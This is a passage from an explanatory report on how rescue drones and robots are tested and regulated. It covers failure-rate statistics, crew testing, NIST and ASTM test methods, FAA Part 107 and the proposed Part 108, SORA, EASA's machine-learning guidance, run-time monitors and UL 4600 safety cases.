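Real flight logs are a good starting point for simulated tests. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) describes Surrealist, a test generator that adjusts simulated obstacles until a simulated flight matches a real one, then varies them to make the flight harder. Engineers could extend this to weather by checking whether a simulator reproduces known failures that they did not use to tune it. A simulator that reproduced 14 out of 14 could still miss up to 19% of such failures. Lowering that limit to 5% would require reproducing 59 out of 59, and few rescue services have records of 59 weather failures.

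Zhao and colleagues suggest a compromise in which clean simulated runs raise the prior confidence instead of counting as real runs. In the drone example, raising it from 50% to 90% would save 243 real flights. But raising it to 95% would remove the need for any real flights, so engineers would still have to agree on how much confidence the simulator can justify.

### Why crews are harder to test

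Testers can run a simulated drone through the same storm 299 times, resetting it each time, but the crew will remember the storm after the first run. Changing the scenario between runs reduces this problem, but the crew still gets better with practice or worse with fatigue.

Crews also differ. Suppose ten crews each complete 30 runs without a failure. If all 300 runs were independent, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 1%. But if some crews always notice a frozen display and others never do, each crew's 30 runs count as only one observation. With ten successful crews, up to 26% of all crews could still be the kind that never notices.

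Real crews are probably somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between two runs by the same crew, a common approximation for the number of independent runs that k crews with m runs each are worth is

km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With ten crews, 30 runs each and a correlation of 0.2, the 300 runs give as much information as about 44 independent runs, which puts the upper limit at roughly 6.6%. Adding crews helps much more than adding runs per crew. Thirty crews with ten runs each would give as much information as about 107 independent runs.

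Tests of how crews respond to a surprise should count each crew as one test, because a crew can be properly surprised only once. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of crews would notice a silent link failure, testers would need all of 29 crews to notice it. The Triage Challenge final had only 18 scheduled runs with medics, shared among four teams. In the Arizona State experiment, nine of 22 crews stopped the cyberattack, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the success rate of about 21% to 64%.

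Testers can learn more from each crew by recording times as well as passes and failures. A crew that notices a lost link after 5 seconds and one that notices after 55 both pass a one-minute limit, but the slower crew would probably fail first on a busier day.

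## What standards and regulators require before field use

A US pilot can legally fly a small drone at a disaster without taking a flying test. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tests pilots' knowledge of subjects such as airspace and communications, but Vertical Aviation International's *Raising the Bar for sUAS* points out that the country has no national standard for their flying skills. Practical tests exist, but most are voluntary. The binding rules mainly protect other aircraft and people on the ground, so a drone can meet them without being able to find casualties.

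### Twenty buckets in five minutes

NIST, a standards institute, cannot regulate, but fire and police departments can build its drone tests with materials from a large hardware shop. In the Open Test Lane, stands holding white and black buckets are 3 metres apart, according to NIST (2021). Each bucket has a ring drawn inside and a target at the bottom. A camera must point straight into the bucket to capture the whole ring rather than only part of it.

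The proctor, who runs the test, first chooses the conditions. Under NIST (2023), the lane can be lighted or dark, and the pilot can face it or turn away and fly by the screen alone. NIST's *Drone Tests and Scorable Scenarios for Evaluating Aircraft Capabilities* (2023) and NIST's *Open Test Lane and Related Scenarios Checkride Scoresheet* give the rest of the procedure:

1. The pilot flies a set path and takes one picture of each of 20 buckets, usually within five minutes.
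2. An unbroken ring in the picture earns 5 points, and a broken one earns 1.
3. The pilot reads out the gaps in five progressively smaller targets, for 1 point each.
4. Touching any object, or straying far from the path, ends the trial.

A pilot has five minutes for 20 buckets, or 15 seconds each. Suppose that on a calm morning a pilot photographs all 20 and gets 18 unbroken rings, for an alignment score of 18 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 92 out of 100. In gusts, the same pilot needs 20 seconds per bucket, reaches only 15 and gets 9 unbroken rings, for a score of 51. The 41-point drop measures how gusts affect that pilot with that drone, which is more useful to a crew than the maximum wind speed on a data sheet. But a proctor working outdoors can't control the wind, so comparing two scores requires knowing the wind on each day.

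Departments can set their own time limits and passing scores for the tests. DRONERESPONDERS's *NIST UAS online course on FAA Safety Team (FAAST) Website* (2021) reports that the Civil Air Patrol and public-safety departments in Texas and Colorado use them to qualify pilots. NFPA 2400, the US National Fire Protection Association's standard for public-safety drones, refers to the tests as job performance requirements, according to NIST's *Basic Proficiency Evaluation for Remote Pilots* (2024). NFPA 2400 is binding on a fire service only if the service or its state adopts it.

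A good score shows that a pilot can put the camera in the right place and read small details. It is weak evidence of how well the pilot can search, since the pilot already knows where the buckets are and the test does not require a person detector. SDM, a security-industry magazine, describes plans to extend the related tests for ground robots to cover the reliability of autonomous behaviour.

### Radio range with a usable picture

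The standards body ASTM International has a separate test for ground robots' radios. The *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Response Robot Radio Communications Line-of-Sight Range* (2021) measures the greatest distance at which a robot can still steer in all directions, control its speed, stop precisely and send back a readable picture. If the robot can steer up to 800 metres away but the operator cannot read the test chart beyond 500, the range is 500 metres. This is more useful than measuring signal strength because it shows how far away the operator can still do the job.

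*Standard Radio Communication Test Method for Mobile Ground Robots* describes an early version of the test, which Remley and Koepke used to compare robots at a Texas exercise in 2008, both in the open and behind simple obstructions. A later method from ASTM International (2012) tests radio range without a line of sight. It lists buildings, rubble, tunnels and electromagnetic interference among the conditions that emergency robots must handle, although a range test covers only some of these.

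The camera test charts use broken rings shaped like the letter C, with details from 20 down to 0.52 millimetres. NIST (2021) specifies 30 repetitions for drones, and NIST (2022) specifies the same number for ground robots. By the zero-failure formula, 30 correct readings in a row would show about 90% reliability, provided they were independent. Both tests score the live picture separately from images recovered afterwards. A weak radio link can blur the live picture without harming the recovered images, so the difference between the scores shows how much detail the operator loses over the link.

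Range tests are less informative about intermittent links. *Initial Assessment of LC2L Procedures*, a NASA paper on lost control links, explains that a link degrades over time and that the moment of "loss" can be hard to determine. A robot with a certified range of 500 metres could repeatedly lose contact at 200 metres if it keeps passing behind parked trucks.

### US flight rules and the unfinished Part 108

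Part 107, the FAA's main rules for small commercial drones, requires the crew to be able to see the aircraft without binoculars, according to Rupprecht Law. It also requires 3 miles of visibility, which excludes most flights in fog. Operators need a waiver or exemption to fly farther than they can see, and according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, they must show how they will detect and avoid other aircraft. Public agencies can instead fly under separate FAA authorisations. These rules do not cover flight inside a building.

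CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* argues that the sight requirement is a serious limitation in disasters, when the area to inspect may stretch for dozens of miles. In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108 to replace the waivers. The rule was not yet in force on 3 December 2026. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that day that the White House had been reviewing the final text since July and that the legal deadline was 7 December. The transport department's chief of staff, Pete Meachum, said the final rule would be very close to what the public had seen, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. The details below come from the proposal and could still change.

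Under Part 108, the FAA would approve an operating area in advance. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, operators would have to ensure "adequate communications coverage" there and have procedures for a lost link. They would also report losses of communication to the FAA, and those reports could eventually provide some of the missing data on how often links fail.

Autonomy Global's *Clear Words, Safer Skies* objects that "adequate" has no threshold, and suggests a link that works more than 99% of the time. In an hour's flight, that would still allow a single outage of nearly 36 seconds, so a useful threshold would also limit how long any one outage can last.

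Under the proposed rules, as summarised by Pilot Institute, a drone-training company, control links within a mile of a group of ten or more people could not use the unlicensed frequencies that Wi-Fi and most off-the-shelf drones share. DroneUp, a drone company, supports a ban because nobody can guarantee reliability on those frequencies. The rules would also require drones to identify and avoid weather they were not built for, and either to survive a lightning strike or to come with a manual that forbids flying when lightning is possible.

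The manufacturer would have to fly at least 150 hours of reliability tests, which DroneXL (2025) describes as 150 hours without a failure that leads to unsafe conditions. By the zero-failure formula, 150 hours without such a failure is compatible with one unsafe failure every 50 hours. If only 5% of the testing took place in rain, those 7.5 hours would be compatible with one unsafe failure every 2.5 hours of rain. A similar practice for low-risk drones (ASTM International, 2020) excludes flight into known icing and assumes the pilot can take contingency action through a control link.

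The manufacturer would also have to keep records of each configuration and its test data, and operators could alter a drone only through a process the manufacturer had approved. Neither requirement specifies how many hours of testing to repeat after a software update. The records might help an investigator explain a crash like Amazon's at Pendleton, but preventing one would probably require new test flights in rain.

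### A flight without sticks

The most disputed part of Part 108 concerns the operator. A *flight coordinator* would watch over one or more drones and could change their speed, height or heading with buttons or a touchscreen, but could not use a joystick or other manual controls. The coordinator would need five hours' experience with the model but no pilot's certificate. Some drones might need no coordinator if the manufacturer's FAA-accepted instructions did not call for one.

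Removing the joystick makes sense for a failing link, because a drone that accepts only occasional commands must be able to fly by itself. But the contests showed that manual control can rescue a machine when its software gets stuck, as it did in the fog-filled tunnel. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, reports that industry groups and many operators objected to the loss of direct control. A heading command will often be enough in open air, but the crew would probably want more control close to a damaged building.

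The proposal also limits staff to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, and requires ten hours' rest before a shift. These rules would prevent the worst schedules, but the pilots at Hurricane Harvey were impaired despite regular shifts and sleep.

A contractor responding to a disaster would need a *civic interest* permit, which requires a government contract and covers up to 25 drones of 110 pounds (50 kilograms) each. These drones could fly over more crowded areas to protect people in imminent danger. Applications for new permits are due at least 120 days ahead, so a county would have to arrange this before hurricane season.

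Many helicopters also fly over disaster areas. Under the proposal, drones would have to give way to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position. Away from airports and the busiest areas, however, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast would have to give way to drones. DroneXL says most police and government aircraft do not broadcast when flying low. A police helicopter crew might therefore have to spot a small drone in the rain, and the drone's operator could not move it out of the way if the link was down. GAO found that the FAA had not yet identified further steps towards two-way communication between drones and other aircraft.

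### Less risk on the ground, less evidence about weather

Regulators outside the US often rely on the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, published version 2.5 in 2024, and the European Union's aviation agency, EASA, accepts it as a way to meet the binding requirement for a risk assessment. The operator works through four steps:

1. Find the ground risk class from the drone's size and speed and the number of people per square kilometre below it.
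2. Find the air risk class from the chance of meeting another aircraft.
3. Combine the two into a level from I to VI.
4. Use the level to look up how much evidence each of 17 safety objectives needs.

The lowest level of evidence is the operator's own declaration. A higher level requires test results or analysis, and the highest requires a check by an independent body.

Suppose a drone less than a metre across flies at under 25 m/s over a riverside village with 400 people per square kilometre, where other aircraft are rare. Its ground risk class is 4 and its SORA level is III, so the operator needs evidence that the drone can withstand the bad weather it may meet. If the village evacuates and only 40 people per square kilometre remain, the ground risk class falls to 3 and the level to II, and SORA no longer requires that evidence. The operator must still state the weather limits and keep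 to them.

Although the storm is the same, the flight needs less proof of reliability because fewer people are below the drone. That is reasonable for protecting bystanders, but the risk class greatly understates how much losing the drone in the river would matter to the two residents still missing.

SORA deals with a lost link partly by requiring a link suited to the operation and partly through *containment*, which means keeping the drone inside an approved volume of air even when something fails. A lost-link procedure that lands the drone within that volume may satisfy SORA but would end the search.

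Level III corresponds to a target of no more than one loss of control per 1,000 flight hours. Demonstrating this through flight hours alone would take about 3,000 hours without a loss of control, 20 times Part 108's 150, although operators can also use evidence from the design. Significant changes to the operation or its safety measures require an updated authorisation. But EU aviation law exempts firefighting and search-and-rescue flights under state control unless a country chooses to include them, so many European crews who would respond to a flood come under national rules instead.

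### A declared envelope for the learned component

SORA has no separate requirements for learned components. EASA covers them in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which is guidance rather than law, and in November 2025 it published a first formal proposal for regulation. The central idea is the *operational design domain*, the stated conditions in which the learned component should work. These can be narrower than the aircraft's operating envelope.

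The developer of a person detector might declare an operating domain of daylight, heights of 30 to 120 metres, visibility of at least a kilometre and no more than light rain. EASA's approach requires the developer to show that the training and test data cover this domain, and to monitor whether the inputs stay inside it during use.

Test data must cover combinations of conditions, which is difficult. If the developer divides five conditions into three bands each, there are 243 combinations. A set of 10,000 test pictures averages about 41 per combination, but could easily contain none that combine a low sun, light rain and maximum height. Some important differences also aren't captured by numerical ranges. A street full of floating furniture may be within every declared range of light, height and rain and still look nothing like the training data.

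The paper also covers how people work with the software, including whether they understand its output well enough to question it. That makes the paper more relevant to rescue crews than most software standards. An enforceable limit still requires a way to measure it, and in ASSURE's fog test, images taken in light fog scored better for quality than images taken in clear air.

### A monitor with one bad sensor

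If engineers cannot fully verify a learned flight controller, they can limit what it does. The 2021 version of ASTM's practice F3269 describes how to build a run-time monitor for this. If the drone is about to cross a safety limit, a switch transfers control from the learned controller to a simpler recovery function, such as braking to a hover. Engineers then need strong evidence only for the monitor, the switch and the recovery function.

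The monitor has to act early enough for the recovery to work. At speed v, with a delay t and braking a, a drone needs a distance of

vt + v²/2a

to stop. At 8 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², that is 1.6 + 8 = 9.6 metres. With a margin of 1.4 metres, the monitor should switch when a wall is 11 metres ahead. However badly the learned controller behaves, the drone then stops in time.

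If rain makes the rangefinder overstate distances by 5 metres, the wall is only 6 metres away when the monitor reads 11 metres. The drone travels another 1.6 metres before it starts to brake, then hits the wall at about 5.4 m/s, even though the monitor, switch and recovery function all worked as designed. At Pendleton, Amazon's software similarly acted on false height readings.

A second sensor helps if the monitor acts on the shorter of the two measured distances and the rain does not affect both sensors. Pairing a lidar with a radar could work, although the drone would brake whenever either sensor falsely detected an obstacle.

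Monitors are also of limited use for person detectors. A simple program can check whether a drone or robot is too close to a wall, but there is no similar limit to check when a detector misses a person. A program that could reliably recognise the miss would have to be a better detector.

### An argument someone can attack

A safety case can bring these separate pieces of evidence together. UL 4600, a voluntary US standard first published in 2020 and written mainly for self-driving vehicles, sets out what the argument should contain. The developer makes a claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. For the flood drone, the main claim might be that after losing its link in winds of up to 10 m/s, it will land without hurting anyone. Supporting it would take at least these claims:

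- The drone recognises the loss in time, including when the link keeps dropping and returning. The evidence is a set of tests with a network emulator.
- It always has enough battery to reach a landing site. The evidence is a wind model and flight logs.
- The landing site is empty. The evidence is the crew's record in exercises.

An assessor can then look for what is missing. The second claim assumes that the drone knows where it is, so the claim fails if the same storm or a jammer disrupts satellite positioning. None of the listed tests would reveal this, but an assessor reading the argument might notice it. UL 4600 helps by listing many hazards and common mistakes to consider, and it requires an independent assessment.

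The standard sets no minimum number of test runs and no acceptable failure rate. Developers must choose measurements that would show in service that a claim in their safety case is wrong, and revise the case when that happens or when the system changes. This suits software that changes often. However, a well-written safety case can be persuasive even when its evidence is thin, especially if the developer is skilled at writing them and the assessor knows little about floods. The standard also mainly covers products that operate without a human driver, so a rescue service would have to add its own claims about what the crew notices.

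### Defence tests with real users

The US defence department has stricter rules for itself. Its 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires realistic testing and, after changes, retesting that includes software regression tests. It also bars semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles from choosing new targets by themselves when communications fail.

A December 2024 manual, DoDM 5000.101, covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems more broadly, including those without targets of that kind, such as search drones. It directs testers to evaluate a system with the people who will use it, in conditions like those it will meet, and to keep testing after it enters service. These documents bind only the department's own programmes. A fire service could copy the approach but would have trouble providing the test ranges and full-time testers.

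| Rule or standard | Status in early December 2026 | Link loss | Weather | Learned components | Operators | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST and ASTM tests, NFPA 2400 | Voluntary unless adopted | Radio range | No fixed wind or rain in the Open Test Lane | No separate score | Timed flying tests | Owner decides |
| FAA Part 107 | Binding | Check of the link before flight | 3 miles of visibility | No specific rule | Knowledge exam | No fixed retest |
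| Proposed FAA Part 108 | Not in force | Coverage, procedures and reports | Drone avoids unsuitable conditions | General software rule | Five hours' experience | Configuration records |
| SORA 2.5 | Accepted way to meet binding EU rules | Suitable link and containment | Stated limits; more evidence from level III | No separate rule | Training, coordination and fitness | New authorisation for significant changes |
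| EASA machine-learning paper | Guidance | Not its subject | Part of the declared domain | Data, tests and monitoring | Human–AI interaction | Analysis of the change |
| ASTM F3269 | Voluntary | Can trigger recovery | Only through monitored limits | Monitor limits their effect | Not its subject | Monitor must still work with the new version |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Part of the argument | Part of the argument | Specific requirements | Mostly outside its focus | Revised safety case |
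| US defence rules | Binding inside the department | Realistic tests | Realistic tests | Covered | Tests with real users | Regression tests |

No document in the table specifically requires a trial in which a learned detector works in bad weather, the link fails without warning, and an ordinary crew has to notice and recover. The defence manual comes closest, but it lets each programme choose which conditions to combine.

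A drone team could therefore pass every test separately and still fail in a flood. Its pilot scores 92 in the bucket lane on a calm day, its radio reaches 500 metres across a field, its detector performs well on recorded footage of haze, and its autopilot returns home when someone switches off the transmitter. During the flood, the pilot is busy with an intermittent radio link, the detector fails to mark anyone in the haze, and nobody records the street as unsearched.

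A joint test can be simple. A department could replace some of the buckets in the NIST lane with heated manikins, wait for a wet day, weaken the radio signal with an attenuator and keep the five-minute time limit. The score would be the number of manikins found, with a penalty for any area the crew wrongly reported as clear.

### When to let a system into the field

Engineers, regulators and emergency managers disagree about how much testing a system needs before its first real mission. Some would field it early under narrow limits, monitor it closely and relax the limits as its record grows. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would work partly in this way. According to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025), smaller and less risky operations would need a permit, while larger ones would need a certificate, with validation tests, a formal training programme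 and more oversight.

The practical case for early fielding is strong because testers cannot schedule storms. NOAA, for example, waited a long time for a wet test day. A drone that must first pass a full set of weather tests might never reach a fire station. Limited missions also help people while testers gather evidence.

Missions flown within the operating limits provide almost no evidence about conditions outside them. A thousand flights without a failure in winds below 8 m/s leave the failure rate at 12 m/s unknown, and a drone that takes off in the lighter wind may have to return in the stronger one. This is the reason for requiring tests at the edges of the limits before field use. Deliberately difficult cases, like the misleading predictions in joint activity testing, can also reveal problems that ordinary use might not show for years.

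Most manufacturers can't realistically prove reliability statistically at every operating limit, since the earlier example of 60 combinations needed almost 18,000 clean runs. Catching frequent failures takes far fewer runs. With 29 clean flights in the next wind band, a service could rule out a failure rate above 10% there. It could make those flights over empty ground before allowing missions in that band, and cancel missions when the forecast comes within one band of the limit. This is much better than relying on a fair-weather record, though it would not make the drone safe enough to fly over a crowd.

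Emergency managers often care more about what would happen without the tool. The Florida managers willing to accept 50% accuracy wanted quick damage maps, but the same reasoning can apply to a search. Suppose one person is missing in each of 20 flooded streets, and a crew on foot can search four streets before dark and find 90% of the people there. The crew will find 3.6 people on average, while a drone that covers all 20 streets but detects only half the people will find an average of ten.

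The same drone can do harm in a smaller flood. With only four streets to search, the crew alone would find 3.6 people on average. If the crew relied on the drone and skipped every street where the detector marked nobody, it would find two. The amount of testing needed therefore depends on whether the drone's results add to a search or replace part of it. In haze or rain, a fire chief could use a partly tested detector to move a street up the search list, but never to remove one.
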